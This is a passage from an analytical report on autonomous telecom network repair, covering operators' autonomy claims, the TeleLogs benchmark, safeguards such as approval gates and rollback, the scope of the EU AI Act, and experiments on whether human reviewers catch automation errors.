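Telefónica's list, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Telefónica advances autonomous network plan, activates edge sites* (2026), mixes very different kinds of work. Planning where to lay fibre leaves plenty of time to catch a mistake, while an automatic repair to Brazil's 5G core could affect calls at once. The company does not claim Level 4 for its whole network. It aims for an average level of 3.75 by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026), and for Level 4 in three of its four main markets by 2030, according to TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026).

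DNB and its supplier Ericsson have better evidence for their level, because TM Forum validated it. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports that the three validated categories (equipment, communications and environmental faults) make up 98% of everyday incidents by DNB's own count. The other 2% may still matter a great deal, since the count doesn't show how many customers each incident affected. In October 2026, DNB was one of six operators worldwide with two partial Level 4 validations.

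China Unicom's assessment is the most informative because CAICT used data from the working network. *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (PR Newswire, 2026), a company press release, reports a diagnostic success rate of 98.3% but does not define a successful diagnosis. The result is impressive if success means that engineers later confirmed the cause, but it shows very little if success means only that the software produced an answer.

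Most of the other results are self-reported. China Mobile told TM Forum that automation had cut major network faults by 80% and saved more than 3,200 person-years of work. TM Forum's *From ideas to impact* (2026) describes a prize won by Indonesia's Indosat, which reported that its system processes 126,000 anomalies a month with over 90% diagnostic accuracy and resolves over 80% of faults by itself. At exactly 90%, it would misdiagnose 12,600 anomalies a month, or about 420 a day. The announcement doesn't give the number that led to a wrong repair.

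None of these announcements includes that figure. A carrier can fix faults faster on average and still cause a few new ones that are much worse. Savings in labour or electricity would not reveal the new faults.

Level 4 autonomy remains rare. In the survey of executives for IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% put their company at that level and 22% expected to reach it in three years. Verdict puts the average operator between Levels 2 and 3 and criticises the impression that some already run highly automated networks. Van der Lande (2025) judged in *Autonomous networks* that early attempts at Level 4 had limited success.

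### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers outside the carriers can check some of the software's abilities with public tests. TeleLogs, which Sana and colleagues released in July 2025, contains problems like the late handover. In each one, a model receives the measurements from a simulated drive, the cell settings and a list of eight possible causes, and has to pick the cause that pushed the download speed below 600 megabits per second. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

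Most of the researchers work for Huawei, which sells network equipment, but anyone can download the data and repeat the test. They tested open models and then trained three of them for the task. They first trained the models on worked solutions written by two other language models, leaving out solutions with wrong answers. They then had the models make further attempts and rewarded each correct cause. A second version of the test shuffled the numbering of the causes and the order of the tables to catch models that had learned superficial patterns.

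| Model | Correct on the standard test | Correct on the shuffled test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, untrained for the task | 18.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, the best model without special training | 33.8% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after training | 87.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, after training | 95.9% | 93.2% |

When the layout changed, the smallest trained model's score fell by almost 12 percentage points and the largest model's by less than three. The smallest had therefore learned some of the patterns the shuffled test was meant to expose. The researchers also had each model answer every question four times and took the most common answer. This raised the largest model's score only from 95.9% to 96.2%. Its remaining mistakes were evidently consistent, so a carrier could not catch many of them by asking the same model again.

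TeleLogs has a more reliable answer key than the test of MAX because the simulation determines the true cause, which avoids relying on experts who disagree. But its problems are simpler than real faults, since each has only one cause and that cause is always on the list. A real cell might have both a damaged cable and a bad threshold, or a software bug that isn't on the list.

The score also covers only the chosen cause, not the reasoning behind it. In the late-handover example, the trained model partly attributed the problem to weak coverage from cell 919, but the phone's signal from 919 was in much the same range as its later signal from 737. An engineer who believed that part of the explanation might tilt the antenna, a different remedy from lowering the threshold.

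The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, included TeleLogs in its Open-Telco benchmarks. Khalifa University's *6G Research Centre* (2025) announced version 2.0 of the benchmarks on 21 October 2025, with further tests of telecom knowledge, mathematics, standards documents and the ability to turn a goal into network settings. The last of these tests, TeleYAML, is the closest to choosing a repair, and the GSMA reported low scores on it for every model. A version of Google's Gemma that AT&T had trained for telecom work came first on TeleLogs.

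Specialised training still seems to help. GSMA's *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* reports that the top three models on the association's leaderboard are all adapted to telecoms, with AT&T's newer OTel 2.0 first. Small differences in score mean little, though. The *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* gives OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b a score of 38% on 100 TeleLogs questions in January 2026. The standard error is nearly 5 points, so the true score could easily be anywhere from 28% to 48%.

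In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (September 2026), Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues tried a different approach, guiding the model's reasoning so that each step fits the network evidence. This improved accuracy and consistency on two 5G datasets, TeleLogs and TelecomTS. They also found that unmodified models often invent facts and reason unstably.

Some newer systems are agents that gather their own evidence. Sana and colleagues describe Auto-RCA, which uses several language models to write and repeatedly revise a diagnostic program for network alarms. This is closer to how an engineer works than choosing from a list, but the task is still diagnosis. A test of repair would let the agent change a simulated network, then count the faults it fixed and the customers it cut off. High scores on TeleLogs are much stronger evidence for using a model to advise engineers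 than for letting it act alone.

### A thousand actions a day

Suppose a carrier's software takes 1,000 actions a day and every wrong diagnosis leads to a harmful change in one cell. Without automatic rollback, an engineer takes two hours to find and reverse each change. With rollback, the system detects 90% of the harmful changes and restores the old settings within five minutes, leaving the rest to the engineer. The 4.1% error rate below corresponds to the best TeleLogs score, and the 1.7% rate to China Unicom's diagnostic success rate. The times and the 90% are invented.

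| Error rate | Harmful changes a day | Hours of disruption without rollback | Harmful changes left after rollback | Hours of disruption with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 41 | 82 | 4.1 | 11.3 |
| 1.7% | 17 | 34 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With an error rate of 1.7%, rollback cuts the disruption by 86%. Most of the remaining disruption comes from the few changes that rollback misses, so detecting harm more reliably would help more than reversing changes faster. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because many wrong repairs do no damage. Restarting a healthy radio unit, for example, wastes a few minutes and leaves the original fault in place.

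Rollback can also undo correct repairs. For example, download speeds can dip after a good repair because a football match has just ended nearby. If the check wrongly reverses 2% of the 983 correct changes, it brings back about 20 faults a day, slightly more than the number of harmful changes. A stricter check would catch more harmful changes but also reverse more correct ones.

The averages would also be misleading if the errors happened at the same time. A carrier could handle seventeen mistakes spread over a country. But if a software update changes the format of an alarm, the system might misread it everywhere and make the same wrong change to hundreds of cells within an hour.

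### Approval, limits, simulation and rollback

The best protection against an error repeated in many places is to limit how much one action can change. A carrier that wants a new handover threshold in 500 cells could let the system change ten, wait an hour and continue only if they work normally. A bad threshold would then affect only 2% of the cells. The limit must also cover the total number of changes, or the system could make 50 small changes in a row without waiting. Limiting the number of cells is not enough for the core network, where deleting a single filter brought down Rogers's network.

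An approval gate stops an action until a person agrees to it. It is most useful against actions that are reasonable on the data but wrong because of something missing from the system's data, such as a concert tonight or a technician already working on the mast. Reviewing 1,000 actions a day at three minutes each would take 50 hours, and the reviewers would probably approve nearly all of them. A carrier could require approval for only the riskiest 5%, which would take two and a half hours a day, but it would then depend on software to identify the risky ones, as Rogers did.

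A carrier can look for unexpected side effects by simulating a change on a copy of the network, often called a digital twin. It copies its settings into a model, replays yesterday's traffic and applies the proposed change there first. In the handover example, the simulation could show phones bouncing between cells 919 and 737 before any customer noticed. However, it can't reveal problems that depend on details missing from the model.

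Telefónica's list of Level 4 uses includes a digital twin of O2 Germany's transport network, which carries traffic between sites, and a tool called NetCheck for "error-free software changes" in Spain. The list, as reproduced by TelecomTV, doesn't include the number of faulty changes either has stopped.

Rollback is for harmful changes that get past the other safeguards. The system saves the old settings beforehand and restores them if the check fails. This requires a connection to the equipment, which a bad change can cut, so the commands need a separate path. Some routers can also restore their old settings themselves if they don't receive confirmation within a few minutes. But emergency calls can fail before the settings are restored, so carriers have a good reason to insist on approval and simulation first for changes that could block such calls, even if rollback is very fast.

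These safeguards work better if they don't all depend on the same model. If one language model diagnoses the fault, rates the risk of the repair and judges whether it worked, a single error can affect all three steps. A fixed rule that reverses any change if the number of calls then falls by a fifth is crude, but it works even if the model has judged the repair successful.

### When the EU AI Act applies

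The AI Act lists "critical digital infrastructure" among its high-risk areas, but most network repair software would probably escape the high-risk duties. European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret the category narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out three conditions that a system must meet together:

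- its maker intends it to be a safety component;
- it serves the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure (or of another listed service, such as electricity or water);
- a government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

Most repair agents fail the first condition. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure by preventing or limiting physical harm or property damage. Software that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre qualifies. The draft explicitly excludes systems for handling trouble tickets, optimising networks and predicting network load, as well as systems used solely for cybersecurity. Lowering the threshold in cell 919 would almost certainly count as optimisation. An agent that also controlled the cooling of an equipment building to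 prevent fires might well be high-risk.

This distinction is hard to reconcile with the Act's reasons for the high-risk category. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, the category exists because failures may endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary activities. Failed calls to an emergency number do this even when every mast and cable is intact. The draft treats software that monitors an electricity grid's stability for anomalies as high-risk. The difference has some basis, since an unstable grid can damage equipment, but someone who cannot call an ambulance is in danger whether or not equipment is damaged.

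The guidelines are still a draft, so the Commission could change which systems count as high-risk. The high-risk duties will apply from December 2027, as they will for credit scoring. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Frequent retraining could make it unclear when a repair model's design has changed significantly.

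### What telecom regulators require

Telecom regulators mostly set rules for outages and let carriers decide how to make changes to their networks. Canada's two-hour notification rule applies whether an engineer or an AI agent caused the failure. Under AKEP's *Regulation on protection measures for electronic communication networks* (2026), Albanian carriers must immediately notify the regulator and the cybersecurity authority of any high- or medium-impact incident.

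The *EC RRG Resilience Guidelines v2.0*, official guidance from Britain's EC-RRG, cover change management and testing for carriers that form part of the country's critical infrastructure. These are general good practices that were not written with self-repairing networks in mind, but a carrier could apply them to an agent by putting its proposed changes through the same process as an engineer's.

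Regulators learn little from outage-reporting rules about agents that usually work. A carrier may have to report a failure that cut off a city, but the regulator may never hear about a small harmful change that the carrier reversed in five minutes. Regulators could ask for monthly counts of automated changes, harmful changes and rollbacks to see whether an agent was getting worse before it caused a reportable outage.

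## Do human reviewers catch wrong recommendations? The experiments

A carrier that requires an engineer to approve risky network repairs, or a lender that has an employee recheck refusals, expects the reviewer to reject the system's wrong recommendations and keep the right ones. But reviewers also overturn right recommendations, so whether review helps depends on how often they do that and how often they catch wrong ones. Experiments since the 1990s have tested this with pilots, students, bank staff and doctors.

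### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 30% of the errors but also overturns 4% of the correct outputs. The reviewer therefore fixes 15 of the 50 errors but introduces 38 new ones among the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 73 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 5% to 7.3%.

If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects and f the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns, then:

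error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review removes ec errors and adds (1 − e)f new ones. It therefore helps only if ec is larger than (1 − e)f, which is the same as:

c ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

With e at 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The reviewer in the example is only 7.5 times as likely.

| System's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn a wrong output than a right one | Highest tolerable share of right outputs overturned, if the reviewer corrects 30% of errors |
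|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.03% |

A more accurate system is harder to improve by review, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that a reviewer could wrongly override. Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right, which an organisation can check from its own records. In the example, only 15 of the reviewer's 53 overrides are right.

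All this assumes that both mistakes are equally harmful, which they often aren't. In the example, review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a wrong override (38 ÷ 15), leaving aside the reviewer's time. At the 1.7% error rate used earlier for a self-repairing network, if both mistakes were equally harmful, an engineer would have to be about 58 times as likely to reject a wrong repair as a right one for review to be worthwhile. But a wrong repair can cut off emergency calls, while rejecting a right one usually just delays it, so an engineer who is much worse at telling them apart could still be useful. When a pilot receives a TCAS resolution advisory, however, wrongly overriding it can be catastrophic.

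### Pilots and a poor route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a computer aid for rerouting flights around bad weather. Ten pilots used each of three versions. In the first, pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. The second also let them ask for the shortest route within limits they chose, such as no turbulence. The third did all this and suggested a route automatically when it found a problem with the original plan.

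On one of the four test flights, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged, because it treated weather forecasts as certain. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose this one, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who saw it automatically. With groups this small, a gap at least as wide as one against four would occur about 30% of the time even if it made no difference which version the pilots used.

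Nine of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, a higher number than in either of the other groups. Several of them looked at the better western route but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They then accepted the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said in the debriefing that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen. A log showing that a reviewer looked at the alternatives is therefore weak evidence that the review worked.

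On another flight, the computer's suggestion removed a step in which pilots would have thought about the risk. All 30 pilots chose to go north of a storm, and 18 of the 20 with access to computer suggestions took the program's route, which passed close to it. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that route, and six kept further away. This difference is too large to put down to chance, although Layton and colleagues considered both routes reasonable. Pilots who sketched had to build the route one leg at a time, so they had to look closely at the point where it turned past the storm, and some then asked what would happen if the storm moved.

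The aid also prevented mistakes. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm, into headwinds that added about eight minutes to the flight and 3% to fuel use. Three sketchers had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with computer suggestions, 19 went north. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than on the better western route.

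### False and missing warnings

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a very simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

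Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the correct information was on the same screen.

On average, the students estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that the aid was nearly perfect does not explain their behavior. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. Overall, the students apparently had enough doubt to check the instructions, but not enough attention or motivation to do it every time.

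The results also provide real data for the formula. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events. On average, the students made up for 5.64 of its 12 failures but responded wrongly to 4.97 of the 88 events it got right, for a score of 88.67. Students without the aid scored 83.68, so the aid improved performance by about five points, but students using it scored less than one point higher than the aid alone. Many of the errors on events the aid got right may have been slips during a busy task rather than deliberate overrides, but they lowered the score by the same amount.

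Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported the two error rates without the overall gain, which makes the aid look worse than it was. The article also describes a test of professional pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of an engine fire. When the warning system then gave a false fire alarm, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

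In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A pilot who believes an engine is on fire has good reason to act quickly, so the shutdown is easier to defend than the students' errors. But the pilots did not do what they thought was right. A bank that asks its staff whether they check the system's advice could get answers that are just as sincere and misleading.

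Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The false-fire test lacked such a comparison, since nearly all its pilots saw the same kind of warning and made the same decision.

### Lenders and recruiters with a discriminatory program

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on human oversight by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a program designed to be fair, and others from a generic one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either program's recommendations, and their oversight did not prevent the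 generic program's discrimination.

The choice of program made more difference. The fair program reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that ran the study.

Unlike the students, the professionals did not follow the machine too readily. In an earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024) said that they "largely ignored AI advice". That is compatible with the equal override rates for the two programs, because people can ignore both equally often. But frequent overrides can add more errors than they remove. If a reviewer overturns 20% of outputs whether they are right or wrong, a system with a 5% error rate ends up with a 23% error rate, 4% from errors left in place and 19% from correct outputs overturned. The professionals resisted the discriminatory program no more than the other one, though this doesn't prove that they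 overrode at random.

Discrimination is also hard to see in a single file. Suppose a bank requires a credit score of 600, and a program takes ten points off every woman's score. A woman who should have 602 points gets 592, and the reviewer sees an ordinary near miss. To find the pattern, someone has to compare hundreds of men and women with similar finances, as New York's investigators did with Apple Card. A lender that gives each reviewer every power the AI Act's oversight rules call for may still need a separate analysis of all its decisions.

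In interviews after the experiment, the professionals tended to put their company's interests before fairness, and Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override. That seems right, since overseers can hardly be expected to look for the errors that matter if their employer has never told them which ones do.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

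The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combinations of people and AI did significantly better when creating something, such as a text or an image. Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people outperformed it, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI outperformed them.

This fits Bainbridge's argument that people are badly placed to check a system that decides better than they do. It also fits the earlier American Express calculation, in which authorisers made the results less accurate by overriding the Authorizer's Assistant whenever they disagreed with it.

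However, the average covers very different tasks, and an organisation may not know beforehand whether its staff or its system will do better. The average also measures only performance on the cases in the experiment. A bank may want a person involved for other reasons, such as giving customers someone to dispute a decision with, or having staff who can take over during an outage.

Advice from a language model can also mislead trained people. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors given the errors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others, although all of them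 had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Their review did not remove the effect of the errors, but the experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

### Training, second reviewers and reminders

Skitka's team also tested ways to reduce the students' errors. A second experiment used 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

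| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 | 36% |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 | 45% |
| They must check the aid, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the third kind of training made a statistically reliable difference. The gain was useful, but these students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. No kind of training improved students' responses to events that the aid failed to announce. Unlike a wrong instruction, a missing one leaves nothing on the screen to prompt a check. Skitka gives no figures for how often the trained students rejected correct instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from general distrust of the aid.

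Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but the reminder had no effect. A reminder that appears with every output, right or wrong, gives no information about which ones to check.

Adding a second person had no effect either. The "copilot" in each pair had to help watch the screen but also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, so the experiment did not test a second reviewer with no other work. Few organisations have such reviewers, though, and the result is evidence against assuming that each extra layer in a chain like SMART's catches additional errors. Skitka mentions a study in which automation bias also occurred in crews of two professional pilots, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

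### Accountability

Making people accountable, by telling them that they would have to answer for their performance, had different effects on students and professionals in these experiments. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots more accountable in a 1998 study, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report the same link for students and pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*.

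Only the students' result shows that accountability causes better checking. The link among pilots could mean that feeling accountable makes people careful, or that careful pilots feel accountable. The experimenters' demand did not work on pilots, probably because they already answer for their decisions to their airline and the regulator. Bank and telephone company staff are probably in a similar position, so requiring another signature on a form may do very little to improve their checking.

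### Deciding before seeing the advice

The pilots who sketched their own routes had to think about the weather before they had an answer, and they chose the poor San Antonio route least often. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, directly tested whether prompting people to think helps them resist wrong advice. In their experiment, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, while others had to ask for its advice or wait for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately.

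Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced their over-reliance most. This is a practical problem because staff who find a step annoying will look for ways around it. For example, a loan officer could type "refuse" in every box to make the system's answer appear.

Deciding first also takes time, and it can make people stick to their own wrong answer. It suits a small number of important decisions, such as whether to approve a change to a network's core.

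### Explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people spot an AI's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint result more than showing the AI's answer and confidence alone. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant effect of explanations on whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone.

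An explanation probably helps more if it contains something the reviewer can check elsewhere. If it says the applicant "missed a payment to a telephone company in March", the reviewer can call the company to confirm this. "Poor payment history" is too vague to check this way and only makes a refusal sound reasonable. Most experiments cannot test this advantage, because participants can use only the information on the screen.

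### Seeded errors

An organisation can also plant known errors among the real cases and tell reviewers whether they caught them. Skitka's first experiment shows that planted errors alone are not enough. The students encountered 12 failures in 100 events and still followed most of the wrong instructions. They had feedback during practice, but the reported procedure includes none during the test.

A better reason to expect some benefit from planting errors is that people miss more of what they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in artificial pictures that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Planting errors makes them less rare for reviewers too. If a reviewer handles 2,000 real cases, 100 of them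 with errors, adding 100 cases with planted errors raises the share of errors from 5% to 9.5%. The experiment did not test office work, though, and reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors if they look artificial.

Seeded errors are more clearly useful for measurement. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100 seeded errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 21% and 39%. The organisation can then check a sample of overrides to estimate how often the reviewer spoils correct outputs, and use the formula to work out whether the review is helping. It must remove the seeded errors before they reach a customer or a live network.

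### From the laboratory to trained staff

The students in Skitka's experiments are a poor model for experienced staff. They had learned the task that day, took part for course credit and had to keep a joystick moving while they checked the gauges. If they missed an abnormal reading, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Someone who reviews credit refusals at a desk has more time and much more practice.

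Yet experience protected reviewers less than one might hope. The pilots in the flight-planning study had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the level or type of their experience and how they performed. The pilots had about an hour and a half for training and the same again for four flights, so they were not short of time. Professionals were also misled in the experiments with the false fire warning, the hiring and lending decisions, and the written medical cases. However, none of these people faced real consequences, and a pilot with 200 passengers on board might check the other fire indicators more carefully.

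Laboratory results are probably too favourable in one respect. Experimenters have to include many errors in order to study them, so the aid in Skitka's study failed on 12% of events and ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half of the second group's cases. A reviewer whose system fails once in 1,000 cases may go weeks without seeing an error. If the results on rare items apply, that reviewer will catch a smaller share of errors than people do in experiments, even though the formula requires the most precise judgement when errors are rare.

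In another respect, the experiments may underestimate how well reviewers catch errors. The students flying the simulator and the professionals judging loan applications had little information beyond what the experimenters gave them. Staff who can get information the system lacks, like the clerk who phones the cardholder, may catch more errors without becoming less willing to accept correct outputs. But the students often did not look at their gauges, which were always right.
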